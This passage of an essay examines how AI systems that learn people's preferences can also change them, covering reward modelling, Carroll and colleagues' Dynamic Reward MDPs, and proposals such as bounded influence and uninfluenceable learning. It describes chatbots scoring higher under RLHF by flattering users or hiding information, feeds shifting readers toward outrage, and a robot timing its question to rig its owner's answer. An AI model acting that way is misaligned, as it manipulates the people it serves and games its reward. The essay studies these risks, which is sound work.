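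If factual claims moved people, the change may have been mainly in their beliefs. A voter who wants less crime may switch to supporting shorter prison sentences because a chatbot has told her that long ones do not reduce it. She now ranks the two policies differently but still wants less crime. If the claim was false, she can change back when she finds out. The writing experiment is more troubling in this respect, because people who did not notice an influence have no particular claim to check.

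### Changes too slow for an experiment

Except for the surveys of risk preference, these studies lasted between a few minutes and a few months, while critics of technology usually worry about effects over years. A short experiment can show that a product can change people, and in which direction, but it can't show whether small effects will add up or fade away.

Suppose researchers randomly assign half of 20,000 people to a new feed for three months and then measure an attitude in standard deviations. Chance alone produces a difference of nearly 0.03 or more between the two halves about one time in 20, and researchers usually dismiss anything smaller as possible chance, so a simple comparison would probably miss a true effect of 0.02. If every three months added another 0.02 and none of it faded, the difference after ten years would be 0.8, which is very large. But the effect could also fade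 as quickly as it did in the phone experiment, where the reduction in use shrank from 19 minutes to 12 between one three-week period and the next. At that rate, only about a sixth of any change would remain after 12 weeks, and the total difference would never exceed 0.024.

A finding of no effect after three months is good evidence against large, fast changes but weak evidence against slow ones. It is just as easy to mistake a temporary effect for a lasting one, since a product may have a striking effect in its first week because it is new, and none a year later.

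Even in a longer experiment, the control group would usually have lived with similar products for years, so the comparison would show the effect of slightly more or less exposure to something that had already influenced them. Adults may also be past the age at which a product would have affected them most. Participants in the phone experiment were 34 on average. The results were much the same for those under 30, but the researchers had no data on children.

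Other kinds of evidence cover longer periods but make causes harder to establish. Long-running surveys can follow people for decades, but people choose which products to use, so it is hard to tell whether a product changed them. Occasionally a company releases a product in a way that resembles an experiment. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. Because students at each college got access at about the same time, the study also captured effects on those who did not sign up. However, it measured mental health rather than preferences.

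A company could study slow changes with a longer version of the experiment proposed for public like counts. It would keep some randomly chosen schools or towns on an older product for several years, then give everyone the same one. Randomising whole communities would capture how people influence each other. But the experiment would be slow and expensive, and a company that makes money from the newer version has little reason to pay for it.

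## Systems that learn preferences and also change them

Many companies run software that estimates what a user wants and adapts to the estimate within minutes. A news feed, music service or chatbot can learn a person's preferences from her choices while its output changes those choices. The usual methods for building such systems nevertheless assume that her preferences stay the same.

### Fitting a reward function to choices

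A reward function is easy to write for a board game, where the rules determine who wins, but nobody can write one for a tactful letter, so developers estimate it from what people choose. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a *reward model* that predicts which answer people will pick, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly on it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, developers infer the reward function from behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes.

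People do not always pick the option they value most, so the method has to allow for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common way of doing this, *Boltzmann rationality*. For a choice between options A and B, it gives

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*U*(A) − *U*(B))))

*U* is the value of an option to the person, and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better one. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random, and as *β* grows, she comes closer to always picking the better one. Suppose a news report is worth 6 to a reader and an outrage piece is worth 2. With *β* at 0.5, she picks the report about 88% of the time. Developers use this formula to find the values that make the observed choices most likely.

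*U* assumes fixed preferences because it doesn't vary with time. Suppose she picks the report 88 times out of 100 in January and the outrage piece 88 times out of 100 in June. Her pooled choices are evenly split, so the best single reward function values the two equally, though she was never indifferent between them. The calculation treats her change of mind as noise, and Keswani and colleagues tried to tell the two apart. Developers could discard the January data, but then they would be deciding that the system should serve her June preference.

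Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can easily say how much quality they would give up for a lower price. They object to using it for an assistant that deals with the same person in many situations over a long period.

### Five items in a feed

A hypothetical feed shows a reader five items, each either a report or a piece written to provoke outrage. At first he rates reports 6 and outrage 2. After one outrage item, his ratings change permanently to 1 for reports and 10 for outrage.

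| Ratings used to add up the score | Five reports | Five outrage items |
|---|---|---|
| Those he holds at each moment | 30 | 42 |
| His original ones | 30 | 10 |
| Those he holds at the end | 30 | 50 |

The outrage feed's total of 42 comes from one item rated 2 and four rated 10. If developers train the feed to maximise the total of the ratings as the reader gives them, training will favour outrage, even if nobody at the company intended to change the reader. This happens only when the feed runs to three or more items. With one item, reports score higher, and with two, the feeds tie at 12.

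The company and a critic can both appeal to the reader's preferences, the company by saying that he is delighted with his feed and the critic by saying that he would have objected to it at the start. Giving his original and final ratings equal weight doesn't settle the disagreement, because both feeds then score exactly 30.

The same numbers could describe a music service, with pleasant background music in place of the reports and demanding music, such as late string quartets, in place of the outrage. A listener rates the quartets 2 until he has really heard one, then rates them 10 and finds the background music dull. Most people would say the service had taught him something. Since the ratings are the same in both cases, the difference must lie in something they leave out. For example, outrage pieces may mislead the reader or damage his relations with his neighbours, whereas quartets do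 neither. Designers could add those effects to the score, but they would have to decide how much each one counts, and the reader might answer that question differently before and after he changed.

The total of 42 is also valid only if a rating of 10 from the changed reader means as much as a 10 from the original reader would have. Outrage may merely have made him more emphatic. If each point he awards after the change is worth half a point on his old scale, the outrage feed scores 2 + 4 × 5, or 22, which is less than the reports score. The outrage feed scores higher only if each later point is worth more than 0.7 of an earlier one, and the ratings can't show whether it is. Elster's comparison of villagers with townspeople needed the same kind of common scale.

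### Dynamic Reward MDPs

This analysis comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, who extended a standard model in AI research. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes a system that takes actions in a changing world and tries to maximise a single reward function. Their *Dynamic Reward MDP* has five parts:

- the possible states of the world
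- the possible cognitive states of the person, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the actions available to the system
- a rule giving the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the action
- a separate reward function for each cognitive state

The reader has two cognitive states, one before the outrage item and one after. The best feed contains only reports if judged by his original ratings, and only outrage if judged by his changed ones. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning no single course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

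They define a system as influencing someone if his reward functions develop differently than they would have had the system done nothing. For the feed, doing nothing might mean showing five reports, as a plain list of the day's news would. Under that assumption, the table shows how their eight notions of alignment apply to the reader.

| Notion of alignment | How it scores the system | Feed it selects | Main weakness |
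|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the ratings held at each moment | Outrage | Rewards changing people so that they give higher ratings later |
| Final reward | By the ratings held at the end | Outrage | Ignores any objection the person had before changing |
| Initial reward | By the original ratings | Reports | Locks in early preferences, yet can still change people |
| Natural shifts reward | By the ratings the person would have had without the system | Reports | Gives up on improving those ratings, yet can still change people |
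| Constrained real-time reward | By the ratings at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | Reports | Rules out teaching along with manipulation |
| Myopic reward | By the immediate rating of the next item | Reports | Overlooks delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of ratings that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Someone has to say which ratings are correct |
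| ParetoUD | Must do at least as well as inaction by every set of ratings the person could reach | Reports | Often allows nothing but inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the rules that reward a system for influencing people. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time uses something like real-time reward. RLHF resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can score higher by flattering them or hiding information. Both comparisons depend on simplifications, but the comparison with RLHF would help explain why chatbots so often tell people what they want to hear.

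Initial reward scores a system by the preferences a person had at the start, so the system gains nothing by changing them. It can still fail, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates the life and no longer wants it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original ambition still determines its score. Initial reward also preserves whatever preferences a person already has. If the reader had joined the feed after developing a taste for outrage, it would have kept serving outrage to him.

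Changing how far ahead a system plans does not solve the problem either. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will favour it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But in the five-item feed, a longer horizon is what makes outrage an effective strategy.

ParetoUD, one of the paper's proposals, is meant to avoid the need to decide which influence is legitimate. It permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer it to inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one that can't be replaced by another that is better for one version of the person without being worse for a different version. In the reader's case, any outrage item lowers the score under his original ratings, so only the five reports pass.

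The same rule would stop the music service from ever playing a quartet. Every rule in the table that protects the reader from outrage also keeps the listener on background music, except privileged reward, which succeeds only because designers can choose one set of ratings for news and another for music. Carroll and colleagues' examples are tiny and invented. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would, and they do not rule out a better ninth rule. But any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the outrage and the quartets alike, so a better rule would need other information. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wants are changing.

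### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its social role, rather than to satisfy a person's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, much as a good nurse does more than what a patient asks for at the moment.

Preferences change in several ways. They can drift without any deliberate choice, or change because people learn facts, reflect, adapt to what they can get, or deliberately take up something new, such as practising an art in order to appreciate it. Harsanyi's proposal to serve informed preferences accounts for learning, but not for changes that don't correct a mistake.

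Roles explain the difference between the outrage and quartets cases fairly well. People go to a music teacher partly to acquire new tastes, but they go to a news service to find out what has happened. A news feed could follow an editor's norms, such as checking claims and not using anger to hold attention, and no one would have to decide which of the reader's ratings should count.

In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Many said they wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias, though they disagreed about its direction. The remaining 82% did not necessarily welcome such influence. Some respondents also set conditions, such as that a chatbot should never sound human unless someone asks it to. A reward model fitted to simple comparisons would probably miss such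 a condition.

The weakness of relying on negotiated norms is that technology can change them too, as the ventilator did for doctors. After a decade of outrage feeds, people might negotiate a very permissive standard for news. Still, negotiated norms have an advantage over learned preferences, because people have to state them and give reasons, which others can dispute. When a company quietly changes one reader's ratings, nobody gets that chance to object.

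### Extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, a fixed procedure for working out people's wants even as those wants change. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and had become more like the people they wished to be, and would serve those wants rather than their present ones. It would act where these imagined wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

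This procedure goes further than Harsanyi's informed preferences because people may grow as well as learn, and they do so together. A man who has always despised his neighbours might want to be more generous than he is, and the procedure would give that wish some weight. It also answers the outrage example, because a reader who understood what the feed was about to do to him would probably not want it.

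Someone still has to specify the procedure, and small choices could matter a great deal. Suppose one simulation shows the reader every report before any outrage, and another does the reverse. If the two simulated readers end up wanting different things, the result depends on the order, and more knowledge would not settle which order is right. Yudkowsky's requirement that wishes agree would prevent the AI from acting on such a result, but if disagreements of this kind are common, the AI will have little to act on.

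Carroll and colleagues classify the proposal as a privileged reward, so Derek's problem applies to it too. An AI could serve the wishes of an idealised person in ways that make the actual person less like that ideal. The idealised person may also be someone nobody could become, and Carroll and colleagues' formal model does not cover cognitive states that a person cannot reach.

### Limits on how far a system may move people

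Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran think that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so the task is to govern it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. They also separate what the software does from the way designers present it, since a company can redesign a page without retraining anything. They then propose five constraints on a system that is trying to improve someone's well-being:

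1. *Inner coherence*: it should not set the layers against each other, for example by feeding a craving that undermines a commitment.
2. *Reflective endorsement*: the person should not regret, at the end, how things went.
3. *Bounded influence*: it may shift preferences only so far and so fast, compared with some baseline.
4. *Epistemic integrity*: it should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
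5. *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain it is about what someone wants, the more it should keep that person's options open.

The third is the easiest to apply to the reader. One way to measure his change is to add the shifts in his two ratings, 5 points for reports and 8 for outrage, for a total of 13. A limit of 3 points per item would rule out the feed. A more gradual feed might move him by 2 points at a time, and only a limit on the total would rule it out.

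By itself, the limit would also rule out the quartets. Kanwal and Tran deal with such cases by allowing a baseline other than inaction. For an educational product, the right comparison may be a human tutor. That is sensible, but it brings back the idea of a role, because designers have to decide whether a product is a teacher before they know how much influence to allow it.

The constraints partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The outraged reader's case would satisfy the second, since he looks back with his changed ratings and regrets nothing. The feed might still violate the fourth if its outrage pieces misled him. Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that students' educational preferences rest partly on inaccurate folk theories and change when someone corrects those theories, so facts can affect what people want.

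Kanwal and Tran call this a sketch and report no experiment that tests it. They leave open how to measure each quantity and where to set the limits. They also admit that using no intervention as the baseline works badly for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction. Helping that person may require a larger shift in preferences than a cautious limit would allow.

### Assistants in a society that changes

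*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, considers the risk that assistants cause too little change in people's values, whereas limits on influence address the risk of too much. It models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that stores an estimate of its user's values. At each step, a user's values shift through chance, the values of people nearby, feedback from circumstances, and a pull towards the assistant's estimate. The estimate averages the user's past values, so it always lags behind their current ones.

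Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed *v*. Leaving out chance and other people, Tomašev and colleagues derive how far the user's values will trail behind the ones that suit those circumstances:

lag = *v*(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*)

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its estimate, and *w* is how fast the user learns from circumstances. With the researchers' default settings (*α* and *λ* both 0.1, *w* 0.05), the lag is 40 steps' worth of change, twice the 20 it would be without the assistant's pull. If the assistant updated its estimate five times faster, the lag would fall to 24.

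In one simulation, circumstances changed suddenly. Users whose assistants had a weak pull (*α* = 0.1) soon adapted, but those whose assistants had a strong pull (*α* = 0.5) stayed badly adapted. They also kept using their assistants heavily, because people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them, and these users and their assistants were out of date in the same way. If institutions follow what people value, they will adapt more slowly too.

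These results come from a simulation without real users, so they follow from the model's assumptions. Success in the model depends on how closely people's values fit their circumstances, and the assistant pulls those values towards the past, so a stronger pull was bound to look worse when circumstances changed. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an anchor to older values might then protect people. But they propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever a user's values stop fitting their circumstances, which would help people adjust to a dictatorship as readily as to a new technology.

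### If wants became easy to alter

The examples so far all involve influence through words, music and images, and people respond to these slowly and unevenly. Drugs, gene editing or devices connected to the brain might one day make wants much easier to change. Appetite-suppressing medicines already let some people reduce a desire they would rather not have. An AI that faithfully served whatever people wanted would then be serving wants that they could change with its help.

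The main danger is a long series of changes that each look reasonable. People might first remove their taste for cruelty, then their jealousy, then their grief at the death of friends. Each generation might approve of the next step, even though the first generation would have been horrified by the last one. None of the steps need involve deception. Requiring only the consent of the people alive at the time would allow the whole series. Giving the first generation a permanent veto could prevent that, but if any earlier century had adopted such a rule, it would have locked in that century's moral errors.

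One reply is that people should change their views about means as they learn but have no reason to change their ultimate ends, so an AI could safely treat those ends as fixed. This would work if people could say which of their wants are ends, but few can. Someone who loves her garden may not know whether she values it for itself, for the exercise, or because her mother kept one. Another reply is that an AI clever enough to change people's preferences would also foresee where the changes lead and warn people. It might, but people would still have to decide whether they minded the changes it predicted.

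### Four tests of legitimate change

If some changes in what people want are acceptable and others are not, designers need a way to tell them apart. Writers on the subject often suggest consent, reflection, reversibility or the absence of manipulation as the test.

*Consent.* Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Whatever the assistant does, it acts against something she asked for. People can also consent to a bad change, as when someone starts smoking knowing that nicotine is addictive. A child who learns to love books has changed for the better without agreeing to it in advance. Even adults cannot fully know what they are agreeing to when they choose an experience such as parenthood, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative,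 until it has changed them.

A change in someone's preferences might be legitimate if the person approves of it after thinking it over. But a reader whom a system has made more outraged will judge the change by his new standards and approve. Asking for approval beforehand has the opposite problem, because people may reject changes that would benefit them. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Many of those people would presumably have rejected the change in advance, yet they were better off for it if the AI's evidence was sound.

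The fact that a change in someone's preferences can be reversed is no evidence that the change was good. Few people would call literacy illegitimate because readers can no longer look at a word in a familiar alphabet and see only shapes. A feed that makes someone contemptuous of half the country for the week of an election may have done wrong even if the effect wears off completely. Elster even treated reversibility as a sign of resignation. Designers who are unsure about a change still have good reason to prefer a reversible one, because it makes a mistake less harmful.

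*Absence of manipulation.* *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) defines manipulation by AI as influence that someone intentionally designed to bypass a person's reasoning. The five-item feed is not manipulative by this definition, because its developers designed it only to maximise ratings. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when such a system gradually shifts users towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes. Without the word "intentionally", the definition of manipulation would cover the feed, but it would also cover far too much else, such as coming to like songs by hearing them often or picking up friends' sense of humour, both of which involve little reasoning.

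The tests are more useful as warnings. If a product fails several of them, its makers should have to explain why the change it causes in people is good for anyone. A feed would fail several if it changed people without telling them, in a way they first opposed and could not easily undo. The quartets would need a much shorter explanation. Both explanations have to cover what outrage or music does in a person's life, which none of the four tests measures.

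### Fixed preferences as a safeguard

The essay *static vs dynamic alignment* distinguishes AI systems that serve what a person wanted when the system was trained from those that serve what she wants now, and argues that the second kind is preferable. An assistant that kept booking meat restaurants for someone who had become vegetarian would serve her badly.

A system scored by how well it satisfies people's present wants can raise its score by changing those wants, which is the argument for caution. In another version of Carroll and colleagues' example, developers train Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. Encouraging healthy habits is hard work and annoys her, while soothing her worries about her health is easier and leaves her more satisfied, so training favours soothing her. Alice ends up content with her fast food, an outcome that would have appalled her when she first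 asked for help. More generally, a system that can change the preferences it serves may shift them towards whichever are easiest to satisfy.

*Reward function learning the value function* describes a household robot that can specialise in cooking or washing but does not yet know which its owner wants. Suppose it scores 10 for washing and 4 for cooking, and the owner is equally likely to want either. If the robot finds out honestly, it will average 7. But if it can wait to ask until the laundry basket is overflowing, when the owner always says "washing", it will average 10. Treating the owner's wish as a settled fact, which the robot's actions can reveal but not affect, removes the reward for waiting. Researchers call this way of learning *uninfluenceable*. A weaker property, *unriggable*, requires only that the robot cannot shift the answer on average.

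This is a reason to keep the preferences in the system's score fixed even if the owner's real preferences change. But the robot will then be slow to respond when she genuinely changes her mind. A compromise is to score the robot by her stated wishes, held fixed for a set period, and then let her revise them. The feed would then select reports, because outrage scores only 10 by the reader's initial ratings. If a friend took the listener to a concert during the period, the listener could add quartets at the next revision.

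The compromise has gaps. Fixing Derek's ambition did not stop his assistant from changing him. Carroll and colleagues also point out that asking a user again what he wants does not undo a change the system has already made, because he will ask for more of the same. Designers could partly correct for this by also consulting similar people who have used a different version of the system, or none at all, to get some idea of what the user might have wanted if the system had not changed him.

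The company can also undo the safeguard without changing how the software scores feeds. Suppose the software scores every feed by each reader's original ratings, but the company tests several versions of the software a year and keeps whichever earns the most. If one version happens to give readers a taste for outrage, and outraged readers stay longer and bring in more revenue, the company will keep that version.
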